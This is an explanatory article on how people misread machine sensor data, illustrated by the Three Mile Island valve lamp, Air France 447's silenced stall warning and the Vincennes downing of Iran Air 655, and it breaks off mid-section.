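# How people misread machine sensor data, and the decisions that follow

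## From sensor to decision, and the valve light at Three Mile Island

People who run power stations, fly aircraft or diagnose disease often cannot directly observe what they have to make decisions about. They rely on a sensor, which turns some property of the world into a signal, and a display, such as a lamp, number, symbol, image or sound, which presents the processed signal to a person. A misreading is a conclusion about the world that the displayed data do not support. People can misread data even when every instrument works and every figure on the screen is accurate.

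Misreadings of sensor data have contributed to a reactor meltdown, an airliner crash and a warship's attack on a civilian flight. Researchers have also studied misreadings outside accidents, among doctors who read scans and people who judge the work of AI systems from pictures. Much of this research belongs to human factors, a field between engineering and psychology that studies how people use machines.

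### The six links

A sensor measures some state of the world, its signal is processed and displayed, and a person reads the display and makes a decision. With a car's fuel gauge, the state of the world is the amount of petrol in the tank. The sensor is a float on a hinged arm, and the angle of the arm sets an electrical resistance. A circuit smooths the signal, a needle displays it, and the driver reads the needle and decides whether to stop at the next petrol station.

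The float in a fuel tank measures the height of the fuel at one spot, but the driver wants to know the volume. Height here is a proxy, a quantity that a machine measures and shows in place of the one the reader cares about. Most instruments depend on proxies, which is fine as long as certain conditions hold. In this case, the car must be roughly level. On a steep hill, the float still measures the height at its spot correctly, but a driver who reads the needle as the volume will be wrong. A sensor can also break, as when the float's arm jams at half full and the needle stays there.

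The circuit averages the signal because fuel sloshes when the vehicle turns, but averaging adds a delay, so a sudden leak shows up late. Larger systems process their signals much more. They filter out noise, merge several sensors into one figure, discard values that look impossible, and reduce a continuous quantity to an alarm that is either on or off. Each step removes information that a designer guessed the reader would not need.

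Displays also fail in more ordinary ways. A dial may be placed where nobody looks, lack a scale, or be labelled with the quantity the driver wants to know ("fuel") when the instrument measures something else. The reader's expectations, habits and tiredness then affect how they interpret it. Even a correct reading can lead to a bad decision, as when a driver knows that the tank is nearly empty and gambles on reaching the next town.

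The late safety researcher Richard Cook called the barrier between people and the technical system they work with the "line of representation". *Your lying virtual eyes*, a post about accidents and software on the blog Surfing Complexity, explains that people above the line cannot directly see or change the system below it. They read displays and send commands through controls, and they infer everything they believe about the system from the displays. A display that merely repeats an operator's command therefore looks like a reading from the system but gives no information about the system's state.

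A bad outcome does not show that anyone misread the data. Whether someone misread them depends on what the displayed data supported at the time. If the float arm jams at half full and the driver runs out of fuel, the sensor has failed, but the driver read the gauge correctly and acted sensibly. Now suppose the needle shows half full, but the odometer shows 600 kilometres since the last fill, and the tank has never lasted beyond 650. Together, these data no longer support "half full", and a driver who still believes it has misread them. A person can also misread a gauge without any bad outcome and never learn of the mistake.

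### The lamp and the valve

The second reactor at Three Mile Island, near Middletown, Pennsylvania, partly melted on 28 March 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* calls it the most serious accident in the operating history of American commercial nuclear power, although the small radioactive releases had no detectable effects on the health of workers or the public.

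In a reactor of this type, water carries heat from the core, which holds the fuel, to the steam generators, where a separate supply of water boils and drives a turbine. High pressure keeps the core's water liquid. A tank called the pressurizer controls that pressure. Water fills the lower part of the tank, and steam fills the top and acts as a cushion. A relief valve on top of the tank opens if the pressure climbs too high.

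Shortly after 4 a.m. the pumps that fed the steam generators stopped. As the generators lost water, they removed less heat from the core's water, which grew hotter and expanded. The pressure reached 2,255 pounds per square inch, about 100 above normal, and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the nuclear reaction, leaving only the smaller heat of radioactive decay. The pressure fell, and at 13 seconds the relief valve should have closed. Until then the plant had behaved as its designers intended, but the valve stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

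A lamp on the control panel went out. The lamp showed only whether electric power was reaching the solenoid, the electromagnet that opened the valve, and did not sense the valve's position. But its label, according to a Wikipedia passage that Surfing Complexity quotes, read "Light on – RC-RV2 open", so an unlit lamp naturally suggested that the valve had shut. The plant had installed the lamp after the same valve stuck open during start-up testing, according to that passage.

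The lamp correctly showed the signal sent to the valve. That signal is a fair proxy for the valve's position only while the valve responds to it. The proxy fails when the valve doesn't respond, which is the situation an operator would want the lamp to reveal.

### Why a high water level looked like enough water

This kind of leak is survivable if the crew keeps adding water. Two large emergency pumps started automatically to add it, but the operators throttled them because of a second proxy.

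The control room had no gauge for the water in the reactor vessel, the container around the core. The NRC explains that a gauge seemed unnecessary because the vessel was always full in normal running. The only water surface in the system was inside the pressurizer, so the crew assumed that if the level there was high enough, the rest of the system had to be full and the core had to be under water. That assumption holds only if there is no steam anywhere except at the top of the pressurizer.

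The level fell at first, then began to rise about 48 seconds into the accident, while the pressure kept dropping. The early rise came from a pump the operators had switched on, which was adding more water than the open valve let out. Then the steam generators boiled dry because closed valves were blocking their emergency water supply, and the coolant heated up again and expanded. At two minutes the pressure had dropped far enough to start the emergency pumps, a step operators call high-pressure injection. Together the pumps delivered about 1,000 gallons a minute, and the level kept climbing.

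About two and a half minutes later Edward Frederick, one of the two control-room operators, shut one pump down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The crew had learned in training never to let the system "go solid", which happens when water fills all of it, including the pressurizer, and leaves no steam cushion, making the pressure hard to control. Frederick later testified that he had concluded from the rising water level that "the high pressure injection was excessive".

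Five and a half minutes into the accident, the water in the reactor began to boil. Steam takes up far more room than the water it comes from, so the bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressurizer, where the level rose further. The operators were using that level as a proxy for how much water the system held, but it was now rising partly because the core was losing water. They thought the system was too full and began to drain it through a separate line. In the first 100 minutes, some 32,000 gallons escaped through that line and the stuck valve, over a third of the coolant system's capacity.

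Other readings pointed to an open valve, or at least to a leak.

| Reading | What it pointed to | What the crew made of it |
|---|---|---|
| Coolant pressure falling while its temperature held steady | Loss of coolant | Gave more weight to the pressurizer level |
| Drain pipe below the relief valve at up to 285°F | Steam flowing through the valve | Heat left over from the valve's normal opening |
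| Alarm for high water in the containment building's sump at 4:11, later more than six feet of water there | A leak or break in the system | Water of unknown origin; they stopped the sump pumps |
| Neutron count above normal at 4:20 | Steam bubbles in the core | Did not recognise it |
| Temperature and pressure rising in the containment building | Hot steam escaping into it | Turned on the coolers and fans |
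| Main coolant pumps shaking hard after 5:00 | Pumps moving steam as well as water | Feared damage and had switched off all four by 5:41 |

The drain pipe's temperature came closest to showing operators that the valve was open. One emergency procedure listed 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve, and another required operators to close the block valve, a backup on the same line, once the pipe reached 130°F. But this valve, or one near it, had been leaking slightly for some time, so the pipe always ran hot. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, had found about 198°F in earlier logs and remembered readings just over 200°F. He recalled seeing about 230°F that morning, which he attributed to the valve having just opened, since the pipe would need time to cool afterward.

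George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, reached the control room at about 4:45 and was baffled too. He had never seen the pressurizer level go off the top of its scale while the pressure was low, and said the two "have always performed consistently". That was true in his experience, because he had never dealt with steam in the reactor.

When the last main pumps stopped, nothing was forcing water through the core. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the twelve-foot-high core may have been above the water, and parts of it reached 3,500 to 4,000°F or more.

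### Automation bias, and where it fits

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow an automated cue and neglect evidence that contradicts it. It can lead to a commission error, which is acting on a wrong cue, or an omission error, which is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. The experiments behind these terms came after the accident and used, among other things, a false engine-fire message. The response to the unlit lamp fits the definition of an omission error well. Nothing on the panel indicated an open valve, so nobody closed the block valve for more than two hours, despite the evidence from the pipe, the sump and the shaking pumps.

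That heading doesn't cover the whole accident, though. The automatic system was right to start the emergency pumps, but the operators overruled it. They trusted the valve light and distrusted the pump control, and both choices fit their belief that the valve was closed and the system had plenty of water.

### How much a reading should count

Each line of the table had an innocent explanation, and no single one proved that the valve was open. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, fixes how far such a reading ought to move a person's belief. In its odds form it is one multiplication:

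posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a hypothesis before the reading, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable the reading is if the hypothesis is true as if it is false.

In an invented example, a ship's radar tracks many contacts (detected objects), 1% of which are hostile. An alarm sounds for 95% of hostile contacts and 5% of harmless ones. The prior odds that a new contact is hostile are 1 to 99. If the alarm sounds for it, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. The posterior odds are therefore 19 to 99, and the probability that the contact is hostile is 19 ÷ (19 + 99), about 16%.

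Among 10,000 contacts, 100 are hostile and set off 95 alarms, while 9,900 are harmless and set off 495. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real, so an alarm raises the probability that a contact is hostile from 1% to about 16%. People who answer 95% are confusing the chance of an alarm given a hostile contact with the chance of a hostile contact given an alarm, which is what the crew needs. A second alarm would raise the probability to about 78% if its errors are independent of the first one's. If both alarms draw on the same faulty signal, the second adds nothing.

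A decision depends on how much harm each mistake would do as well as on the probability, so a 16% chance is ample reason to look again but a poor reason to open fire.

An alarm's silence is also evidence. If the alarm in the example stays quiet, the likelihood ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, and the chance of a hostile contact drops to about one in 1,900, so people are right to relax. The lamp at Three Mile Island would go dark once power to the solenoid stopped, whether the valve had closed or stuck. Its likelihood ratio was therefore 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. The dark lamp looked like a silent alarm, but it gave no information about whether the valve had stuck.

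The likelihood ratio for the drain pipe's temperature grew with time. In the first few minutes, a hot pipe was about as probable with a closed valve as with an open one, because the valve had just let steam through. Zewe's explanation was a good one then. But a pipe below a closed valve cools. An hour later the temperature had hardly changed, which was far more probable if the valve was still open, so his explanation was no longer a good one. The slight leak had also made high readings ordinary, which weakened the evidence from any reading near 200°F. It did much less to explain 285°F.

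Closing the block valve would also probably have done little harm if the relief valve was already shut, so even a modest chance that the relief valve was open would have justified trying.

### Operators, training or the control room

The dispute over blame began almost at once. The NRC's *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), dated eight days after the accident, listed six potential "human, design and mechanical failures" behind the damage. Four months later, Victor Stello, the head of the agency's inspection office, put more of the blame on the crew. At the NRC's *Briefing on Results of IE Investigation of TMI Incident* (1979), he told the commissioners that the accident was preventable despite all the inadequacies inspectors had found in equipment and training. The plant had a procedure for falling coolant pressure, and Stello believed the core would have survived if the operator had followed it.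 When a commissioner pressed him, he narrowed his claim, saying that a stuck valve might still have counted as an accident but that the core damage and the release of radioactive material were preventable.

Stello also conceded that in many cases the plant's staff had broken a rule because they believed they were doing the correct thing. His colleague Norman Moseley warned the commissioners that such an investigation focuses on what went wrong, and agreed that it would leave an unbalanced impression. The investigation was also limited to what the company and its staff did. Other inquiries covered the designers, suppliers and regulators, so this one had little basis for blaming them.

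The President's commission under John Kemeny, one of those other inquiries, accepted much the same facts. It found that the accident would have been a minor inconvenience for the company if the operators had left the emergency pumps running, but it differed over why they had not. It thought their training had not prepared them for such an accident and was partly responsible for turning a small event into a grave one. The operators had learned to fear a system that was too full, and they had never seen a high water level together with low pressure, either in the plant or in training simulations.

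There is equally concrete evidence that the control room was at fault. About a hundred alarms went off within minutes, and Craig Faust, the other control-room operator, told the commission he had wanted to throw away the alarm panel because "It wasn't giving us any useful information." Two lights showed that the emergency supply to the steam generators was closed off, but a yellow maintenance tag covered one of them, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. The crew took eight minutes to discover the problem. The closed supply did little damage itself, but it drew attention away from the leak. According to the passage that Surfing Complexity quotes, the readout for the drain-pipe temperature was behind a seven-foot instrument panel, effectively out of sight.

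Stello was right about what would have saved the core, but that doesn't fully explain why the crew went wrong. The procedures they broke conflicted with a rule they had learned thoroughly, never to let the system go solid, and the pressurizer reading made that rule seem to be the one that applied. The 130°F limit on the drain pipe no longer worked as a warning because the plant was running with a leak that kept the pipe above it. Kunder, who arrived fresh, was no quicker to see the answer. When several trained people make the same mistake, the cause is more likely to be something they share, which here was their training and the control panel.

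The crew had good reason to believe the lamp in the first minute, given its label. But they misread the situation when they still believed at five o'clock that the valve was shut and the system full, because by then evidence from the sump, the pipe, the pressure and the pumps all contradicted it. The NRC now attributes the accident to a combination of personnel error, design deficiencies and component failures, and the changes that followed included new operator training as well as better instruments and controls.

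The crew finally closed the block valve at 6:22, but witnesses disagree about whose idea that was. Leland Rogers, the reactor supplier's representative at the site, remembered asking about the valve during a conference call. Frederick testified once that a supervisor arriving for the next shift had suggested closing it, and another time that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to do. In two of these three accounts, the suggestion came from someone who had not been in the room when the lamp went out.

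## Air France 447: a stall warning that stopped while the aircraft was still stalled

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Its stall warning had stopped while the aircraft was still stalled and falling, because the warning had lost its data. An alarm that goes quiet for this reason can mislead people, much as a dark lamp at Three Mile Island led the crew to believe that a valve had closed.

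Search teams raised the two flight recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres almost two years after the crash. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by France's air accident investigator, the BEA, uses them to reconstruct the last minutes almost second by second. At about 2:02 a.m. Universal Time, the captain went to rest and left two copilots in the cockpit. The one in the right seat, who was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, was flying. The one in the left seat, who was 37 and had 6,547 hours, was monitoring the flight.

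### How ice produces a false speed

An aircraft works out its speed through the air from two pressures. A pitot tube points forward and catches the oncoming air, which gives the total pressure. Other sensors on the fuselage measure the static pressure, which is the pressure of the surrounding air. At modest speeds, the relation is:

speed = √(2 × (total pressure − static pressure) ÷ air density)

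Jets need a corrected version because air compresses at their speeds, but in both versions the speed falls to zero as the two pressures become equal.

The A330 has three heated pitot tubes, each with its own speed calculation. In a dense cloud of ice crystals, a tube can take in crystals faster than its heater and drains can remove them. The crystals then form a plug inside the tube, although no ice builds up on the outside. The measured total pressure drops towards the static pressure, and the calculated speed drops with it. The plug usually clears within a minute or two.

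The computers derive other figures from the same pressure, so those go wrong too. The BEA gives the example of an A330 cruising at 35,000 feet in a 30-knot headwind. If ice cuts its measured speed from Mach 0.8 to Mach 0.3, the indicated airspeed falls from 272 knots to 97, the indicated altitude drops by about 300 feet, and the calculated wind changes from a headwind to a 249-knot tailwind.

### Why the autopilot disconnected

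The A330 compares three airspeed measurements to guard against a single bad sensor. The flight-control computers normally use the middle value. If one value differs too much from the other two, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two then differ too much, the computers discard both. Another check trips when the airspeed in use falls by more than 30 knots in one second, which suggests that several pitot tubes have iced up at the same time.

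Two of the three speeds dropped at about 2:10:04. The autopilot needs at least two valid sets of air data, so it disconnected at 2:10:05 and an alarm sounded. The flight controls also changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". A control law is the set of rules computers use to translate the pilot's sidestick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Under normal law the A330 cannot stall, even if the pilot holds the stick fully back. Alternate law lacks that protection and relies on a stall warning.

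All this was a reasonable response to bad data, but it suddenly left the pilots with an aircraft that was harder to fly. The safety researcher David Woods calls this a "bumpy transfer of control", a phrase that Surfing Complexity applies to the accident.

### What each pilot could see

| Time | Speed on the left display | Speed on the right display | Warnings and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 to 2:10:08 | Drops briefly, then falls towards 60 knots | False by 2:10:07 at the latest | Autopilot and automatic thrust disconnect |
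| 2:10:10 and 2:10:13 | False | Probably false | Two stall warnings, each under a second |
| 2:10:36 | Correct again, 223 knots | Uncertain | Aircraft near 37,000 feet and climbing |
| 2:10:51 | Correct | False | Continuous stall warning begins |
| About 2:11:06 | Correct | Correct again, 185 knots | Stall warning continues |
| About 2:11:45 | Invalid | Invalid | Stall warning stops |
| After about 2:12:17 | Valid at times | Valid at times | Stall warning returns at intervals |

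The left speed display was wrong for 29 seconds and the right one for up to 61, partly because the left-seat pilot, trying to help, switched the right display to the third speed source. The ice in the right-hand tube was about to clear, but the third tube was still blocked, so the change prolonged the false reading.

The pilots soon noticed the problem, and at 2:10:16 the left-seat pilot said "we've lost the speeds". The computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the central fault screen didn't show this. It listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and flight protections. It also gave a maximum speed but no minimum, so the pilots could have inferred that the danger was flying too fast.

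An arrow beside the speed scale may have strengthened that impression. It shows the speed predicted for ten seconds ahead from the recent trend, so when a tube thaws and its reading jumps up, the arrow indicates acceleration. The BEA calculated that the arrow on the right-hand display probably indicated acceleration around the time the continuous stall warning began, although the aircraft had by then lost speed in a steep climb.

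### How the warning fell silent

The angle of attack is the angle at which oncoming air meets the wing. A larger angle gives more lift up to a limit. Beyond that limit, the airflow breaks away from the wing and lift drops, which is called a stall. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose to reduce the angle.

Sensors on the fuselage measure the angle of attack, but they need enough airflow to give a meaningful reading. The A330's designers therefore added a rule. If all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, the system treats the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and the stall warning cannot sound. The rule prevents false alarms in conditions where the sensors are unreliable. On flight 447 it had a different effect:

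1. The right-seat pilot held the nose up, the angle of attack passed the warning threshold, and from 2:10:51 the warning sounded without a break.
2. The aircraft lost speed, peaked at about 38,000 feet and began to fall with its nose still up. Air now met it from well below, and the angle of attack exceeded 40 degrees.
3. The pitot tubes pointed too far away from this airflow to catch much of it. The measured speeds collapsed again, although the ice had cleared.
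4. Once all three were below 60 knots, the system rejected the angle-of-attack readings. It no longer had a valid angle to compare with the threshold, and the warning stopped after 54 seconds.
5. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the measured speeds rose and the angle-of-attack readings became valid again. They were still far above the threshold, so the warning came back.

The stall warning could stop when the pilot pulled the nose up, which made the stall worse, and start again when he lowered the nose, which was the correct response. Pilots expect a warning to stop when the danger has passed. On at least two occasions the right-seat pilot responded to the returning warning by pulling the nose up, and the warning stopped. Silence was about as likely in the deepest part of the stall as in safe flight, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1 and it gave almost no evidence about whether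 the aircraft was stalled.

It's less clear that anyone on board took the silence to mean the aircraft had recovered. At 2:12:02 the right-seat pilot said "I have no more displays", and his colleague agreed that they had no valid indications, so they knew they had lost much of their data. The captain was in a worse position to judge. He returned at about 2:11:42, seconds before the warning stopped. The altitude was about 35,000 feet, the same as when he had left, but the aircraft was falling through that level at roughly 10,000 feet a minute.

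The stall warning stopped too late to explain how the crew lost control. They had already failed to respond effectively to 54 seconds of continuous warning, and the BEA thought recovery was probably impossible by the time the warning became intermittent.

Bad speed data had cut the warning short once before, in the first seconds. The warning's angle-of-attack threshold depends on the Mach number, and when all three Pitot tubes iced up, the falsely low Mach reading raised it to about 10 degrees. The warning should have lasted until about 2:10:15 and then sounded again. Instead, the pilots heard two fragments, which were easy to dismiss as a fault.

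### The bars that came back, and the missing angle

The flight director is a pair of green bars on each pilot's main display that show how to pitch and roll to follow a chosen path. The bars disappear when fewer than two sets of air data are valid. They return by themselves once two sets have been valid for about a second, whereas the autopilot and automatic thrust stay off until a pilot presses a button. Their automatic return looks like a sign that the data are good again, even when two iced tubes are giving the same false speed. In two earlier incidents, crews re-engaged the autopilot while two matching speeds were both wrong.

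Before the icing, the flight director bars on flight 447 showed the pilots how to hold 35,000 feet. The bars then disappeared and came back several times with a different target. When they returned at 2:10:26, the target was a climb of 6,000 feet a minute, about the rate at which the aircraft was already climbing. When they returned at 2:10:47, it was 1,400 feet a minute, and they stayed for 53 seconds, through most of the continuous stall warning. Following them could have led the pilot to hold the nose about 12.5 degrees up. A line of text on the display showed the new mode, but neither pilot read it out.

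The BEA thought the right-seat pilot probably tried to follow the bars, perhaps believing they would keep him at cruising level. The evidence is indirect because the recorder stored whether the bars were visible but not where they were, and investigators had to calculate their positions. The aircraft's pitch stayed close to the bar's calculated position, which fits the theory but doesn't prove he was following it.

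The aircraft measured the angle of attack and used it to trigger the stall warning, but no display showed it to the pilots. The red and black strip that normally marks the stall speed on the speed scale disappeared when the computers rejected the air data. The pilots could still see pitch, the angle of the nose to the horizon, but pitch is a poor proxy for angle of attack in a steep descent. At the last recorded moment, the nose was 16.2 degrees above the horizon while the aircraft was falling about as fast as it was moving forward.

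The BEA argued that only a direct readout of angle of attack would let crews recognise such a situation quickly. That is plausible for the first 54 seconds of the continuous warning, when the readings were valid. Later, a gauge that followed the 60-knot rule would have gone blank, although a blank gauge would be less likely than a silent alarm to make pilots think the aircraft had recovered. A gauge would also be wrong if its sensor were faulty. Surfing Complexity mentions the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which an automatic system pushed the nose down in response to false angle-of-attack data.

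### Why the nose stayed up

The loss of speed data did not force the aircraft into a climb. When the BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds without the pilot's inputs, the aircraft gradually rolled to the left, but its pitch and altitude hardly changed. Any explanation therefore has to account for why the right-seat pilot pulled the nose up, why he held it up and why nobody corrected it.

Startle explains the first pull well. The autopilot had disconnected at night, in turbulence, in an area that already worried the pilot, and the aircraft was rolling. His displayed altitude had also dropped by about 330 feet, largely because of the false pressure reading, and he may have been trying to regain it. The BEA found it much harder to explain why he kept pulling. It suggested that he was absorbed in controlling the roll, or that, perhaps without quite intending to, he was acting on an earlier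 wish to climb above the cloud.

The BEA studied 13 earlier cases of unreliable airspeed on A330s and A340s. Like the crew of Flight 447, these crews had a procedure for flying safely without a speed reading, which was to disconnect the automatic systems and set a known pitch and thrust. The recordings and crew accounts showed no sign that any of them had used it. Pilots in similar incidents often doubted the stall warning too. Unlike Flight 447, however, these aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, apart from some deliberate descents.

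A 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM came closer to the Air France case. Both pilots pulled the nose up after the autopilot disconnected, but they pushed it down hard when the stall warning sounded, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

Missing the procedure and distrusting the warning were therefore common reactions, which suggests problems with training and design. The Air France copilots had practised the approach to a stall at about 10,000 feet, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. They had no training in flying manually at high altitude, where the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5 degrees below the warning threshold. Their simulator session on unreliable airspeed also included none of the fault messages that filled the screen on flight 447.

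The long climb set this flight apart, and better teamwork might have stopped it. The left-seat pilot noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend, but he never gave a target pitch or altitude. The right-seat pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop climbing. On this aircraft, one pilot cannot easily see what the other is doing with his sidestick. At 2:11:37 the left-seat pilot took control, and the right-seat pilot took it back almost at once without saying so. The captain had also made the less experienced of the two his deputy and left no instructions for crossing the storm area.

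The recordings don't establish what the pilots believed. Neither pilot mentioned the stall warning, which could mean that they did not register it or that they had decided it was false. An altitude alarm had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. The right-seat pilot applied full thrust, as if he feared a stall, but kept the nose up. Later he said "I have the impression we have speed", moved the thrust levers to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes, as if the aircraft were flying too fast. The flight recorder did not store the speed shown on his display, and there was no video of the instruments.

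### Recommendations and early changes

The BEA made 41 recommendations, many of them about search and rescue, air traffic control and oversight. It asked the European and American regulators, EASA and the FAA, to consider requiring an angle-of-attack indicator. It also asked EASA to do the following:

- review how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds
- decide when a visual stall warning should accompany the sound
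- review the automatic return of the flight-director bars, and make them disappear or give suitable guidance during a stall warning
- study a dedicated message for cases where the computers detect a problem such as blocked pitot tubes

Other recommendations covered manual flying and stall recovery at high altitude, training pilots to handle surprise, and recording both pilots' displays. European rules require recipients to report what they have done or are considering in response, but the recommendations take effect only if someone acts on them.

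Air France had already started replacing its older pitot tubes, and its first modified aircraft was ready on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. It finished by 11 June and later switched to another manufacturer's tubes, partly because of an EASA directive. That summer it added a simulator session with high-altitude flight in alternate law and an approach to a stall. From March 2010 its captains had to name their relief, who would sit on the left and monitor the flight. These measures made the fault less likely and prepared crews better for it, but they did not change the cockpit displays.

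### A display that shows how the data fit together

The request for a dedicated message is based on the assumption that people will cope better if a display helps them find the bad data. Bijsterbosch (2015) tested a related idea in air traffic control in *Ecological Interface Design*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. The 16 participants were aerospace students and researchers rather than a sample of working controllers, though some had worked on air traffic control.

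They guided simulated aircraft through a sector at three times normal speed. Their map showed radar data. A separate diagram used the position reports that each aircraft broadcast about itself to mark the headings and speeds that would bring a chosen aircraft within five nautical miles of another. In some scenarios, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles from its real one, which made the diagram wrong while the map remained correct.

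Each scenario included four suggestions for avoiding a conflict, which participants believed came from automation. Participants had 30 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion before it took effect. When an aircraft was reporting a false position, three of the four suggestions would have created a conflict with that aircraft.

Eight participants used the basic diagram. The other eight could also point to an aircraft on the map to highlight the danger zone it produced, or click on a zone to find the aircraft that produced it. This made it easier to compare the two sources. If a zone did not fit the aircraft's place on the map, one of the positions had to be wrong.

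Comments from both groups showed they could tell something was wrong, but the group with the linked display was better at finding the faulty aircraft. The difference was statistically significant in both simple traffic (p = 0.027) and complex traffic (p = 0.022), meaning chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Complex traffic made the fault harder to find.

The effect on decisions was less clear. Participants often accepted wrong suggestions, and the linked display did not significantly increase the number they correctly rejected. With only eight people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Rejections were also an imperfect measure, because some participants rejected good suggestions in favour of their own solutions. People with the linked display tended to take longer to respond, but the difference was just short of significant (p = 0.051).

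The participants also had advantages that the Air France pilots lacked. Bijsterbosch had told them to check every suggestion against the radar map, and the map was always correct. On flight 447, all three speed readings were wrong for several seconds. Comparing sensors reveals a fault only when their readings differ, and tubes that ice up in the same way can give the same wrong speed.

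## Iran Air 655: accurate radar data misread aboard USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook a climbing airliner for a fighter coming down to attack. Their data about the approaching aircraft was accurate, unlike the speeds shown to the pilots of flight 447. The ship fired two missiles at Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. All 290 people aboard died.

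Vincennes was in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, when both sides were attacking merchant ships. That morning Iranian gunboats fired on the cruiser's helicopter. From 06:43 Universal Time the ship fought them with its guns, and the battle took it into Iranian waters. Commanders had warned of attacks over the 4 July weekend, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, where military and civilian aircraft shared an airport. A year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked another American ship, USS Stark.

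Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, compared the ship's data tapes with the crew's testimony and found that they conflicted on what the aircraft was, what code it was sending and whether it was climbing or descending (Fogarty, 1988, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*).

### Radar tracks and identification codes

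Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that combines radar, computers and displays to track and engage targets. The radar measures a contact's position, height and movement, but the operators could not tell from it whether the contact was large or small. People had to identify the type of aircraft, and Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to do it.

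They used Identification Friend or Foe (IFF), in which a ship sends a coded radio query and a transponder on the aircraft replies automatically. Military and civilian aircraft both reply in Mode III, so a Mode III reply doesn't rule out a fighter. Mode II is military, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner that could use it. A Mode II reply is therefore strong evidence of a military aircraft, as long as it comes from the aircraft in question.

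When an operator selected, or "hooked", a contact, the console displayed its number, range, bearing, course, speed, altitude and IFF replies as text. The captain, Will Rogers, sat in front of large screens that showed contacts as symbols on a map.

### The seven minutes

The table gives distances in nautical miles and times in Universal Time. The radio messages were taped, but nothing recorded the crew's internal voice circuits, so most of the right-hand column depends on what people remembered afterwards.

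| Time | What the ship's recorders held | What the crew reported or later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New contact over Bandar Abbas, 47 miles away at 900 feet, sending Mode III code 6760; track number 4474 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy"; several people recall hearing that fighters had taken off |
| 06:48 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet and climbing; track number changes to 4131 | An operator checks the airline timetable |
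| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet; 6760 still the only code | The identification supervisor reports a Mode II reply, code 1100, and a possible F-14; the ship radios its commander about an inbound F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship radios that it will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away; one officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | 9,200 feet at 22 miles, about 10,000 at 20 | A radio warning gives the altitude correctly as 10,000 feet; two operators recall that the contact was starting to descend |
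| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles, 12,000 at 14 | One operator recalls 11,000 feet at 15 miles, which was right; two others recall about 7,700 and 7,800 |
| 06:54 | 12,370 feet at 12 miles, 380 knots; 13,500 feet when the first missile hit, 8 miles from the ship | Several people recall 6,000 to 8,000 feet, and one recalls 445 knots |

Rogers turned the firing key at 06:54:05, and the first missile hit 38 seconds later. He had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds. For much of that time he was occupied with the gunboats and a jammed gun, and the ship was turning so hard that books and loose equipment fell off the consoles.

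The radio warnings are the best evidence that the correct altitudes were available in the room. Between 06:49 and 06:52 the crew read out altitudes of 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet, and each matched the tapes. Some of these warnings were addressed to an "Iranian fighter", so people were reading the altitude correctly even while misidentifying the aircraft.

Standing local orders labeled every contact that originated in Iran an assumed enemy, so the label did not come from a sensor reading. Checking the timetable did not correct it. Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late, and Samuel Cox, the Navy's chief historian, says in *The Fog of War* (2018) that the sailor who checked found no flight listed. Cox adds that the sailor was working in a dark room and that a change of time zone complicated the timetable.

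### A military reply from somewhere else

The identification supervisor read the IFF replies on a separate unit, the remote control indicator, which showed replies from a limited band of distance called the range gate. When he hooked flight 655 as it left Bandar Abbas, he set the gate over the airfield. He kept the aircraft hooked for almost 90 seconds as its symbol moved towards the ship, but the gate stayed over the airfield. He would have had to move it by hand to keep querying the same aircraft.

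Any reply from the airfield would now have appeared on his unit while the airliner was the selected contact. The weather made this more likely because a layer of air near the sea was trapping radio waves and carrying them unusually far, an effect called ducting. A military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas could therefore have answered the ship's query. US intelligence had linked the code he saw, 1100 in Mode II, with Iranian F-14s.

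Fogarty concluded that this was how the supervisor attached the reply to the wrong aircraft. Nobody identified the aircraft that sent the reply, so the explanation is an inference, though a good one. The main Aegis computers, which match each reply to a particular track, never recorded a Mode II reply from flight 655. Two other operators also remembered seeing code 1100, but the tapes don't support their accounts.

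Based on one brief, doubtful reply, an operator tagged the contact "F-14" on the large screen. The tag did not show how strong the evidence behind it was. The tactical information coordinator, who passed air reports to the rest of the team, queried the aircraft again and got only Mode III. That should have weakened the case for an F-14, at least a little, but the tag remained on the screen.

### One number, two aircraft

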